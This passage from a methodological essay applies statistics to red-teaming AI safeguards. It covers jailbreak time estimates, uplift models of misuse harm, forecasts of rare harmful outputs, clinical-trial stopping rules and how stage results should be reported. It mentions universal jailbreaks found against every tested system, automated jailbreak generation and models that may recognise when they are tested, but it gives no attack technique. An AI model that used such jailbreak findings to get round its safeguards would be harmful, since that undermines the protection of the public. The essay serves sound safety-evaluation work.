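Two tests can show a large difference but give a poor estimate of its size. Suppose the chance of success per hour is constant for each system, so that some campaigns take a quarter of the average time and others take twice the average. If one campaign against each system gives times that differ by a factor of 40, the 95% interval for the ratio of the average times runs from just above 1 to nearly 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, especially since the expert had to invent something new, but the true ratio could easily be 5 or 200.

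The choice of systems also matters. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says that his team takes about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Comparing one provider's model with another's could therefore show a tenfold "improvement" within a single month. AISI also says in its report that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and types of misuse measured. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

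Later figures don't extend the comparison. AISI's six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for cyber misuse, so it can't be added as a third point to the two biological tests. According to a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The UK AI Security Institute's list of red-team posts runs to November 2026, and no title on it mentions an updated time trend. To establish a trend, AISI would need to run several campaigns against each system, keep the type of misuse fixed, use attackers of similar skill, and include any campaigns that ended without success.

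### From attackers' hours to an estimate of harm

Even a reliable figure for attack time doesn't tell a developer whether a system is safe enough. Seven hours might deter someone who is merely curious, but not someone prepared to spend six months. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues deals with this through an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds to the harm that would happen anyway. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is

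a × D × the average of p(T),

where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the damage if one succeeds, T is the time a person is willing to spend, and p(T) is the chance of success within that time. Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. If getting around them takes 40 days, someone who would have needed 20 days with an unprotected assistant needs 60 days for the same chance of success.

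In the following invented example, 100 people try each year, and safeguards make every day's worth of help take three days to obtain.

| Gives up after | People | Chance without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

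The unprotected assistant adds 2.75 successes per year, and the protected one adds 0.45. A red team can help estimate the delay, which accounts for the difference between the last two columns, but not the number of people or how long they would persist. If ten of the 60 least persistent people would keep going for 180 days, the successes added by the protected assistant rise by two-thirds, from 0.45 to 0.75 per year, with no change in the system or the red-team results. Clymer and colleagues take these inputs from surveys of experts and call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

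The delay is partly extrapolated too. Red-team members may get only a few requests answered before their time runs out, so the developer has to extend their curves to estimate how long dozens of requests would take. The delay also includes hours that nobody worked, because the developer doesn't ban red-team members' accounts in the main test and instead adds a separate team's estimate of the time they would have lost to a ban.

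#### When attackers share a jailbreak

The weakest assumption is probably that each person's attempt is independent, because attackers talk to each other. If one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, the delay almost disappears for everyone, and the expected successes in the example rise from 0.8 back to 3.1 per year.

Clymer and colleagues recognise this and simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices who gain an effective assistant still need time to finish what they are doing. A developer that reacts within a month can therefore repair the safeguards or restrict access first. This argument doesn't require safeguards that never fail, because the developer can respond while attackers are still working.

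It applies only to harms that take a long time to carry out. If a few requests were enough to cause serious damage, the developer would learn of the jailbreak too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. News of an easy method could attract more people, which would shorten the three months.

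### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

An uplift model extrapolates from the hours attackers spend, while Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the number of queries, using each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. Even if each query has only a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Their method rests on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maxima. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a simple pattern as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues apply it as follows:

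1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, counts as a one-in-1,000 score.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the size of the deployment.
5. Convert the score at that point back to a probability.

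Suppose the line passes through a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Testers who never saw a harmful answer can therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about once in 60 tries.

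The forecast is sensitive to small errors at the start. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%, less than a fifth of the original forecast. The line depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can easily change the forecast this much.

The published errors are consistent with this. For the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. For both to hold, the other 28% must have missed by a factor in the thousands on average. The average absolute error was still below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small, but the method is meant to forecast small probabilities. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It underestimated the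 risk 72% of the time, more than twice as often as the main method.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether forecasts could help a red team decide how to spend its budget. The team could generate attacks with an expensive model or with a cheaper one that produced more queries for the same money. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of settings, while always choosing the model that was more often the better option would have been right in 54%. Forecasts were more useful when the choice mattered most: where the true risks differed by a factor of more than 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

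The largest deployments they checked were less than 1,000 times the size of the test. A developer that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate a thousand times further than anyone has verified.

### How effort figures go out of date

Copying a universal jailbreak may take minutes, even when discovering it took days. In AISI's first test, the expert needed only ten minutes because someone else had already found the vulnerability and made it public. If AISI had tested the same system before then, its expert might have needed hours. Evaluators should report the time to discover an attack separately from the time to reuse one, and list the public methods the attackers knew.

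The same problem arises between stages of a single test. Attackers who return for a second stage use what they learned in the first, so their second-stage time doesn't include all the effort behind a success. If they break the repaired system in five hours after needing 20 the first time, the repair may have made the system weaker, or they may have learned how it works. The developer can record earlier hours separately and include some new attackers in each stage. If the new attackers need as long as the first group did, the returning attackers' experience is the likelier explanation for their faster success.

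Automation can invalidate an estimate of human effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a technique exists, the hours an expert needed without it may no longer represent a typical attacker's effort. Clymer and colleagues describe a red team that would keep working after release, searching the internet for new jailbreaks and even buying them, as real attackers could. A developer that can't do this continuously should at least date its effort figures and repeat the measurement when a major new attack method becomes public.

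## What carries over from clinical trial monitoring and what does not

Medical researchers were deciding when to stop a test long before AI developers were, and some methods in the previous sections, such as survival curves and the orderings of outcomes in a staged test, come from clinical trials. Parts of clinical trial monitoring carry over to red-teaming with little change, but others depend on facts about patients and drugs that have no equivalent in red-teaming.

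### How a trial is monitored

In a typical large trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and follow them for months or years. An *interim analysis* is a planned look at the results before the trial ends. The trial's protocol sets thresholds for stopping early because the treatment clearly works, because it does harm, or because the trial is unlikely to show a benefit. Researchers call the last of these stopping for *futility*.

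The thresholds for harm and benefit need not be equally strict. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, describes the REBOA trial, which tested a balloon that blocks the aorta to slow severe bleeding. The researchers planned to check the results after 40 and 80 patients and stop if there was at least a 90% probability that the balloon reduced survival. They would declare success only after 120 patients, and only if there was a 95% probability that it improved survival.

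*Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities* (Hagar, Golchi and Klein, 2025) explains that researchers often judge futility by the chance that a trial would succeed if it continued. A red team can do the same calculation. Suppose a developer plans 46 attack campaigns, will allow one to succeed, and sees one succeed in the first ten. The system can now pass only if the other 36 all fail. If the developer considered all attack success rates equally likely before testing, the chance of that is 5%, so the developer might as well stop testing and start on repairs.

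The main international guidance on such designs is E20, a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released for comment, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), recommends "nonbinding" futility limits, which researchers can ignore without raising the false positive rate. The developer's limit is also nonbinding. If the developer keeps testing after reaching the limit and the system passes, the false pass rate is still 4.8%, because stopping early could only have failed the system.

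An *independent data monitoring committee* reviews the interim results. Under the draft, its members should come from outside the company running the trial, have no other role in it and include a statistician experienced in interim monitoring. The company, the doctors and the patients should not see the running results by treatment group, because they might then change their behaviour in ways no later analysis could correct. For example, patients who heard that early results were poor might drop out.

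ICH released its draft E20 guideline on adaptive designs in June 2025, and the European Medicines Agency collected comments for the ICH working group, according to EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only one final guideline from ICH's June 2026 assembly, on good clinical practice. One report of the assembly's November 2026 meeting, *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026), covers Hong Kong's admission and does not mention E20. ICH may since have adopted a final version, so E20's status is worth checking before citing it.

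### Five looks at a 5% threshold

Suppose a treatment has no effect. If researchers test it at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is 14.2%.

Published guidance sometimes gets this figure wrong. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)* gives 23% for five looks, which is the figure for five independent tests, 1 − 0.95⁵. But each look includes all the earlier data, so successive results tend to agree and the true figure is lower. PANDA similarly gives 9.75% for two interim analyses and a final one, which is the figure for two independent tests. The correct figure for three equally spaced looks is 10.7%.

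A *group sequential design* keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. The two best-known sets of *stopping boundaries* date from the 1970s. Pocock's uses the same p-value threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's makes stopping almost impossible at first and becomes less strict as the data accumulate.

| Look | Share of the data | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
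|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |

Pocock's boundary stops more trials early, but a trial that reaches the end with a p-value of 0.03 has failed, even though that result would have been significant without the interim looks. For a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the maximum number of patients is also about 21% larger than in a trial with a single analysis, compared with under 3% larger for O'Brien–Fleming.

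Both boundaries assume that researchers know the number and timing of the looks in advance. *Error spending* relaxes this by treating the 5% as a budget. The researchers choose a function that says how much of the budget they may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is available. A common choice that behaves like the O'Brien–Fleming boundary is

4 × [1 − Φ(2.241/√t)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It allows 0.3% by the halfway point, 2.4% by t = 0.8 and the full 5% at the end. If a meeting of the committee is late and more data have arrived, the researchers recalculate the limit for the new t. They still need a planned maximum, which an e-process does not.

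These boundaries are a poor fit for small numbers of campaigns. Suppose a developer plans 60 campaigns, checks the results after every 12, and wants to show that the success rate is below 10% with a 5% chance of a false pass. With one-sided boundaries and exact probabilities, Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming give the same rule. The system passes after 48 campaigns with no successes, or after 60 with one. The false pass rate is only 1.6%, so the developer does far more testing than its target required. With so few campaigns, the number of successes moves in steps too large to match the boundaries closely. Calculating a plan directly works better, as for the two stages of 30 described earlier.

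### What early stopping does to the estimate

A stopping boundary limits how often an ineffective treatment appears to work, but an effective treatment can still appear better than it is. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for the STOPIT-2 study, explains that results fluctuate as data accumulate and that a stopping rule tends to end a trial when they are at a random high.

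STOPIT-2 compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that did not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. At that ratio, if completed trials found that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, a trial that stopped early would find a reduction of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together did not show a significant benefit. The gap was no smaller when the stopped trials had used a formal stopping rule, and it was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths.

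In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, a later review of the controversy, Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) maintain that trials stopped early overestimate effects on average, sometimes by a large amount. In a published letter about STOPIT-2, Berry, Carlin and Connor deny that there is any substantive bias. Berry and Connor disclosed that they worked for a company that designs adaptive trials.

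The disagreement depends partly on which trials one averages. Among trials with one interim look at the halfway point, an O'Brien–Fleming limit and an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, about 21% stop early, and their estimates average 68% too high. The other 79% continue, and their estimates average 9% too low because the trials with the most favourable first halves have already stopped. Across all the trials, estimates average 7% too high. Comparing stopped trials with completed ones therefore exaggerates the method's overall bias, but a reader of a single trial that stopped early should still expect its estimate to be too high.

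Readers of red-team reports are usually in the second position. If 5% of campaigns against a system would succeed, then under the plan with two stages of 30 the system has a 21% chance of passing at the first stage, and its report will show a success rate of zero. The upper bound of 9.5% covers the true rate here, but a reader who sees only the raw rate has no sign that the true rate is above zero.

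### The trial of Veru-111

PANDA uses a COVID-19 trial to show how early stopping can go wrong even when researchers follow the rules. The trial tested Veru-111, also called sabizabulin, in adults hospitalized with moderate to severe disease. It assigned two patients to the drug for every one to placebo and compared deaths within 60 days. The researchers planned one interim analysis, after 150 patients had completed 60 days.

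On 29 March 2022, after 198 patients had enrolled, the trial's planned size fell from 300 to 210. The 150 patients in the interim analysis now made up 71% of the total instead of 50%, which raised the p-value limit under the spending function above from 0.003 to 0.016. The analysis took place ten days later. The result met the new limit, and the trial stopped on the independent committee's recommendation.

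Among all 204 patients, 78.4% of those on the drug were alive at day 60, compared with 58.6% on placebo. The published interval for the odds ratio, 1.37 to 5.58, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0045. The committee acted on the result from the first 150 patients, but a p-value of about 0.0045 would have stopped the trial under the new limit and not under the old one. Error spending permits a change in a trial's planned size if nobody bases the change on the interim results. When the change comes ten days before the analysis, outsiders will want evidence that it wasn't based on those results.

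The percentages imply 29 deaths in each group, or 58 in total, far below the 500 events at which STOPIT-2 found less exaggeration. If six fewer placebo patients had died, a simple test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

The company hoped for an emergency authorisation, but the FDA declined in 2023. FDA staff had raised concerns with their advisory committee about the small sample, the high death rate on placebo, differences between the groups in other treatments and in how long patients had been in hospital, and the failure of similar drugs against COVID-19. None of these concerns was about the stopping boundary, which deals only with chance. Similarly, a valid stopping rule for red-teaming does not show that the attackers were skilled or the requests realistic.

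### Where the comparison breaks down

Clinical trials recruit patients because they have a disease, without knowing who will recover. The patients are not a random sample of everyone with the disease, but random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair. In red-teaming, attackers choose each attack because they expect it to work, and a test of one system has no comparison group. A 5% success rate in testing therefore doesn't show that 5% of attacks outside the test would succeed. It probably overstates how often ordinary users would get a prohibited answer, and it may understate how often better attackers would. Randomly assigning campaigns to the old and new versions of a system would allow a fair comparison between versions, though it would not make the attacks representative.

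A drug's formula also stays the same throughout a trial, so the first 100 patients still provide evidence about the product the company wants to sell. Group sequential boundaries depend on this, because each interim analysis pools all the data so far. The FDA draft does allow a trial to drop one of two doses at an interim analysis, but the researchers must name both doses beforehand. Developer B could not have named its repairs in advance, because it did not yet know what needed repairing.

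Trial statisticians can also test each stage separately and combine the results with weights fixed in advance. This controls the false positive rate even when the design changes. But if the system is repaired between stages, so that each stage tests a different version, a significant combined result shows only that at least one version had an acceptable success rate. That might not be the version the developer plans to release.

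Most clinical trials estimate an average effect. A drug that prevents 100 deaths and causes one may be well worth approving, and the one death does not refute the claim that it saves lives. But one reproduced attack does refute the claim that nobody can break a system. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a successful attack with the caution that trial monitors apply to early results, and wait for statistical significance before acting. A low average success rate also does not rule out a rare method that always works.

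Trials and red-team tests also stop early for different reasons. Every additional patient on placebo may be missing a better treatment, so researchers who see a large benefit can feel obliged to stop. Mueller, Montori and colleagues, in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, argue that stopping early also raises serious ethical problems because it produces exaggerated results. Other researchers sometimes begin or continue similar trials after one has stopped for benefit. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* interprets this as implicit disagreement with the claim that stopping was ethically required.

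Running another 20 red-team campaigns doesn't deprive anyone of treatment, so the pressure to stop after good results comes from the release date and the budget. Drug companies face commercial pressure too, but stopping a clinical trial early can at least suggest that the results were too good for the trial to continue ethically. Readers can't infer that from a red-team test that ended early. Stopping early to repair a dangerous weakness clearly makes sense, but a developer has little reason to allow an early pass unless it has planned one to save expert time.

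The last difference is that attackers learn from one campaign to the next, whereas one patient's recovery does not help the next patient recover. If new patients resemble earlier ones, statisticians can work out how the results at successive looks are related, and therefore where to set the boundaries. That assumption fails when attackers improve. Suppose their chance of success is 2% in each of the first 30 campaigns and 20% in each one after that. There is a 55% chance that the first 30 will all fail, and even a forecast based on the true 2% rate would underestimate the success rate in the next 30 by a factor of ten.

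Some trials have a milder form of this problem. PANDA advises researchers to ask whether a trial stopped for futility before its staff had fully learned to deliver the treatment. Readers of a report on a clean stage should likewise ask whether it ended before the attackers had learned how to attack the system.

### Closer relatives in medicine

Early cancer trials often give every patient the same drug and count how many respond. This is much closer than a large randomised trial to counting successful campaigns against one system. Many of these early trials use a two-stage design that the statistician Richard Simon published in 1989.

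Suppose a response rate of 10% would make a drug uninteresting and 30% would make it promising. Under one of Simon's designs, researchers treat ten patients and stop if no more than one responds. Otherwise they treat 19 more, and the drug goes forward only if at least six of the 29 respond. A drug with a true rate of 10% has a 74% chance of stopping after ten patients and a 4.7% chance of going forward. A trial of such a drug treats 15 patients on average, and Simon chose the sample sizes and cutoffs to make this average as small as possible.

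His designs stop early only when results are poor. A developer could do the same with the plan that allows one success in 46 campaigns, by checking the results after 20 and failing the system if two or more have succeeded. As in the two-stage plan, this doesn't change the pass rates. It saves campaigns almost entirely on weak systems. If the true success rate is 10%, the test averages 30 campaigns instead of 46, and if it is 1%, the test averages almost 46.

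The arithmetic carries over well if the system stays fixed and the campaigns are independent, but the consequences of passing are different. A drug that passes one of these trials normally goes on to a larger one, so a false pass wastes money and exposes more patients to a poor drug, but does not by itself put the drug on sale. An AI system may be released to the public straight after it passes red-teaming, so a 5% false pass rate that is tolerable for screening drugs may be too high for red-teaming.

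Trials with a single group of patients also monitor *toxicity*, meaning serious side effects. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, describe rules that stop a trial when the number of patients harmed reaches a limit. If p₀ is the highest tolerable rate, N the planned number of patients and n the number evaluated so far, one family of limits is

np₀ + c√(p₀(1 − p₀)) × n^Δ × N^(0.5 − Δ).

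The first term is the number of harmed patients expected at the tolerable rate, and the second is a margin for chance variation. The constant c sets the rate of false alarms. With Δ = 0.5 the margin grows with the square root of n, as in Pocock's boundary, and with Δ = 0 it stays the same, as in O'Brien and Fleming's.

Toxicity rules, like red-teaming, compare a count of bad events with a maximum rate, but they assume the treatment is tolerable and stop the trial only on strong evidence that it isn't. With a 10% limit, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a single look after 30 campaigns, such a rule would reject a system only if seven or more campaigns succeeded. A system would pass with six successful campaigns, an observed rate of twice the limit, whereas the 30-campaign plan described earlier allows none. Because toxicity rules are designed to detect danger, a developer should not use one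 to show that its system is safe.

The method of counting unfinished cases is more useful. Martens and colleagues count a patient who is halfway through the observation period, with no side effect so far, as half a patient. In their simulations, using this partial information reduced expected toxicities by at least 20% compared with waiting for a yes-or-no result from each patient. By the same method, ten finished clean campaigns and four that are clean at the halfway point would count as 12. This assumes that successes are spread evenly over a campaign. If attackers spend the first half building tools, the four unfinished campaigns provide much less evidence.

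Clinical trial monitors also distinguish patients whose observation is incomplete from those who can no longer have the side effect because of another event, such as death from a different cause. They count the second group in full. Similarly, a red team could count a campaign in full if the system's safeguards ended it by banning the attacker's account, and in part if the attacker left for another project. But if a real attacker could open a new account and continue, the ban has only delayed the campaign.

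### Practices a red team can adopt

The most useful things to borrow from trials are their procedures. The plan a developer registers before testing should state the stopping rule and separate planned changes from unplanned ones. E20 covers only changes the protocol allows for in advance. A developer can't plan what a repair will contain, but it can plan which findings will lead to one, how much testing will follow, and which earlier results will still count.

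Independent review of interim results needs some adjustment, because attackers have to know whether their own attacks worked. The FDA draft addresses a similar problem in *open-label* trials, where patients and doctors know who is receiving which treatment. It strongly recommends that they still not see the overall results by group. Attackers could likewise see their own results but not the running total, which an independent reviewer could use to decide whether the system has passed. The reviewer would have to tell the developer about a dangerous weakness before the stage ends, but repairing it would end the stage anyway.

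The record of interim looks should include informal ones. If a shared screen shows the number of successful attacks, anyone who can see it can check the interim results at any time, even if the plan includes only two looks.

Tests also produce results after they have officially stopped. Under the draft, trials that stop early should report both the interim analysis and a second one that includes the data that arrived later. Suppose a developer stops after 29 clean campaigns while three others are still running, and one of those three then succeeds. The bound was 9.8% when the test stopped, but an ordinary calculation for all 32 campaigns gives 14.0%. The report should include both figures.

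CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, has had an extension for adaptive designs since 2020. Most of the items the extension adds have direct equivalents in red-teaming.

| What a trial should report | Equivalent for a red team |
|---|---|
| The planned adaptations and the data that guide them | The planned stages, and the results that lead to a repair, a pass or more testing |
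| The decision criteria, whether they were binding, and the planned and actual timing of each look | The stopping rule, any departures from it, and the date and number of campaigns at each look |
| How the researchers kept interim results confidential | Who could see the running totals |
| Statistical methods that allow for the adaptations | How the bound allows for early stopping and repairs |
| The decisions taken and the interim results behind them | Every repair, stop and continuation, with separate results for each stage |
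| Data to show whether the participants were similar from stage to stage | The attackers' skills, tools, access and hours in each stage |

In a trial, comparing the patients enrolled at each stage is a check for changes that should not have happened, such as healthier patients enrolling after an interim look. Red teams routinely change between stages, so readers need to know how the team changed to interpret any fall in successful attacks.

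## Writing and checking the report

By the end of testing, a careful developer has a registered plan, the result of every campaign and a record of its repairs. Its report should let someone who saw none of the testing work out what the results support. It needs five parts, in this order:

1. the claim the developer set out to test, copied from the plan
2. a log with one row for each stage
3. the analysis, in enough detail for a reader to repeat it
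4. the claim that the evidence about the final version supports
5. what nobody tested

The claim in the fourth part is often weaker than the one in the first. A developer that publishes only the later claim hides how far its results fell short of its plan.

### The stage log

The developer whose three stages produced three, one and then no successful campaigns might publish the log below. Suppose it planned to show that fewer than 15% of campaigns would succeed against the version it released. The details are invented.

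| Stage, version and dates | Attackers and access | Hours planned / spent | Stopping rule | Why the stage ended | Successful campaigns | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: version 1, 2–20 March | 20 specialists working separately, one campaign each; the product as users see it | 400 / 400 | After 20 campaigns | Rule met | 3 (4th, 9th and 17th) | Retrained the input filter |
| 2: version 2, 6–24 April | Same people and access | 400 / 360 | After 20 campaigns | Rule met | 1 (12th) | Added an output filter |
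| 3: version 3, 11–22 May | Same people and access | 400 / 240 | After 20 campaigns | Rule met | 0 | None |

The developer should also report the stopping rule for the whole test, because the upper bound depends on it. If the developer planned to stop after three stages whatever happened, the 20 clean campaigns in the third stage give an upper bound of 13.9% for version 3, which meets the 15% target. If it planned to keep repairing the system until a stage was clean, the earlier schedule for repeated retesting applies, and the same 20 campaigns give a bound of 22.4%, which misses the target.

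The column for hours matters here too. Campaigns in the third stage averaged 12 hours, compared with 20 in the first, perhaps because the attackers had run out of ideas. In the first stage, they had one success for every 133 hours. At that rate, there would be about a 17% chance of seeing no successes in the third stage's 240 hours, even if the repairs had done nothing. If the third stage had run for the full 400 hours, that chance would have been 5%.

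Each version label should cover the whole system named in the plan and change whenever any part of that system changes. Readers can then tell whether the last row describes the system that users will get.

#### Unfinished and discarded stages

Suppose the developer had started testing version 3 a week earlier, stopped after eight campaigns because the test service kept failing, and then begun again. One of the eight campaigns had succeeded. If the developer leaves out those eight campaigns, the bound for version 3 is 13.9%, but counting them gives one success in 28 campaigns and a bound of 15.9%, which misses the target.

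The developer might be right to exclude the eight campaigns. For example, if the fault had switched off a filter, they were attacks on a different system. But readers can judge the exclusion only if they know the stage took place, so the log should include the stage, the reason for excluding it, and the bound calculated with and without it.

A developer can also find good reasons to discard a stage more easily after a bad result. A slow interface may seem to invalidate a stage with two successes but seem like a minor nuisance in a stage with none. The developer can reduce this risk by recording each fault when it occurs, before anyone checks the results. It can also number each stage when it begins, so that readers can see from a gap in the numbers that a stage is missing.

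### The analysis, the conclusion and the limits

In the analysis, the developer should identify the log rows behind each figure. It should also give the unit of testing, the method used to calculate the bound, the judge's error rates and the reasons for treating campaigns as independent. In the example, each specialist ran only one campaign in the third stage, so that stage has 20 independent trials if the specialists did not share ideas.

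The conclusion should state the version, the kind of attack and the upper bound on the success rate, as in "Fewer than 13.9% of campaigns like those in stage 3 would succeed against version 3, at the 95% confidence level." A conclusion such as "The system is robust" leaves out all three.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives an invented example of a claim about a red-team set of 2,400 prompts. The example states the exact model version and that the testers had disabled all the safeguards. It then lists what nobody measured: the judge's error rate, the difference between test conditions and real use, and the effect of the model recognising that it was under test. A reader can see that the result concerns the model's abilities and is not evidence about the safeguards.

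Someone who did not write the report should recalculate every figure from the log and check that the surrounding sentence describes it correctly. Even this example needed a second reader, because the claim about the 2,400 prompts omits the number of harmful responses, and the word "reduces" is wrong in another claim, where the refusal rate rises from 71% to 94% with training.

### What existing standards ask for

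Developers can take much of this content from existing standards, though they will probably have to add the stopping rule themselves.

Kaur's template is the most detailed on statistics. It has 22 fields to complete for each harm category and each model. These include the trial unit, exact counts of trials and harmful results, the upper bound, the success rate against a positive control, and the strongest claim the design supports. Kaur argues that developers already hold the data for every field. That seems optimistic for the positive control, because even a developer with a suitable system needs attackers to spend time on it.

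One of the template's formulas is also easy to misuse. It adjusts the sample size n for several responses to the same prompt, so n must be the number of responses, not the number of prompts. The Claude 2 test described earlier had 328 prompts with five responses each, or 1,640 responses. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 547. A developer that entered the number of prompts, 328, would get 109 instead.

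*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under the checklist, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. It should also explain what results would have falsified its conclusions, whether the developer registered those conditions in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The checklist is for benchmarks and excludes red-teaming. It has no entry for a stopping rule, probably because a benchmark ends when the model has answered every question.

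The US guidance most relevant to red-teaming is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends documenting each red-team exercise's goal and the attackers' expertise, resources, access and time. It also recommends including the attackers' own interpretation of the outcome, which could show that they were close to succeeding when time ran out.

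| | Exact version | Stopping rule | Order of stages and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur's template | Model only | No field | No field |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Yes, with active safeguards | No entry, but covers conditions set in advance | No entry |
| Draft by the U.S. AI Safety Institute | Level of access, but no exact version | Time available, but no rule | Suggests red-teaming again if the developer adds safeguards |

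NIST's newer drafts don't fill these gaps. AI 800-2, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of test. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft method whose four stages are steps in designing an assessment, not blocks of testing.

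The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, and the institute provides a short template for developers. It followed these with the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A developer using the principles could set its stages and stopping rule in the same plan.

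The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, as the research centre CSET explains, but is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that a test measures what it should and that its results apply outside the test. Nobody can reproduce a red-team test without knowing which version of the model was tested and when testing stopped, so a developer has good reason to report both under the code. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

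The nearest match to a record of repairs is in *Best Practice* (2026), a document on automated evaluations that excludes red-teaming. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK, the US and Japan. *Best Practice* asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to document what they changed at each step, why, and how the change affected the results. A red team could keep the same record for changes to the system.

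### How far published reports fall short

Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents, mentioned in the first section, found exact counts of harmful outcomes and trials for only one result. None of the documents gave the information about related trials that a reader needs to interpret such counts. The documents are no longer recent, with dates ranging from 2023 to May 2025 for the newest, the system card for Claude Opus 4.

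Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their comparison, but no single test came close. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report gave conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

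All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were independent of the developers but not of the standard. They reduced the risk of unfair scoring by having two people assess most tests separately and inviting the companies to object. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean they ignored it.

Reed and colleagues also found a case where the choice of method hid a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A red team can also miss a difference between models if its success criterion is too easy to meet.

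Other reviews suggest that reporting may be getting worse. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reports of outside audits as inconsistent even within the same company, and notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods in much detail.

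Developers can publish more results without making them easier to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined how three developers report on monitoring their models' written reasoning. All three now publish results, but Anthropic defines some of the measures differently, which makes its figures hard to compare with the others'.

These audits relied on what developers had published. An auditor who sees only published material can notice that a report lacks a denominator, but not that the developer discarded a stage. Checking whether a log is complete requires access to the developer's own records.

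### What developers can safely publish

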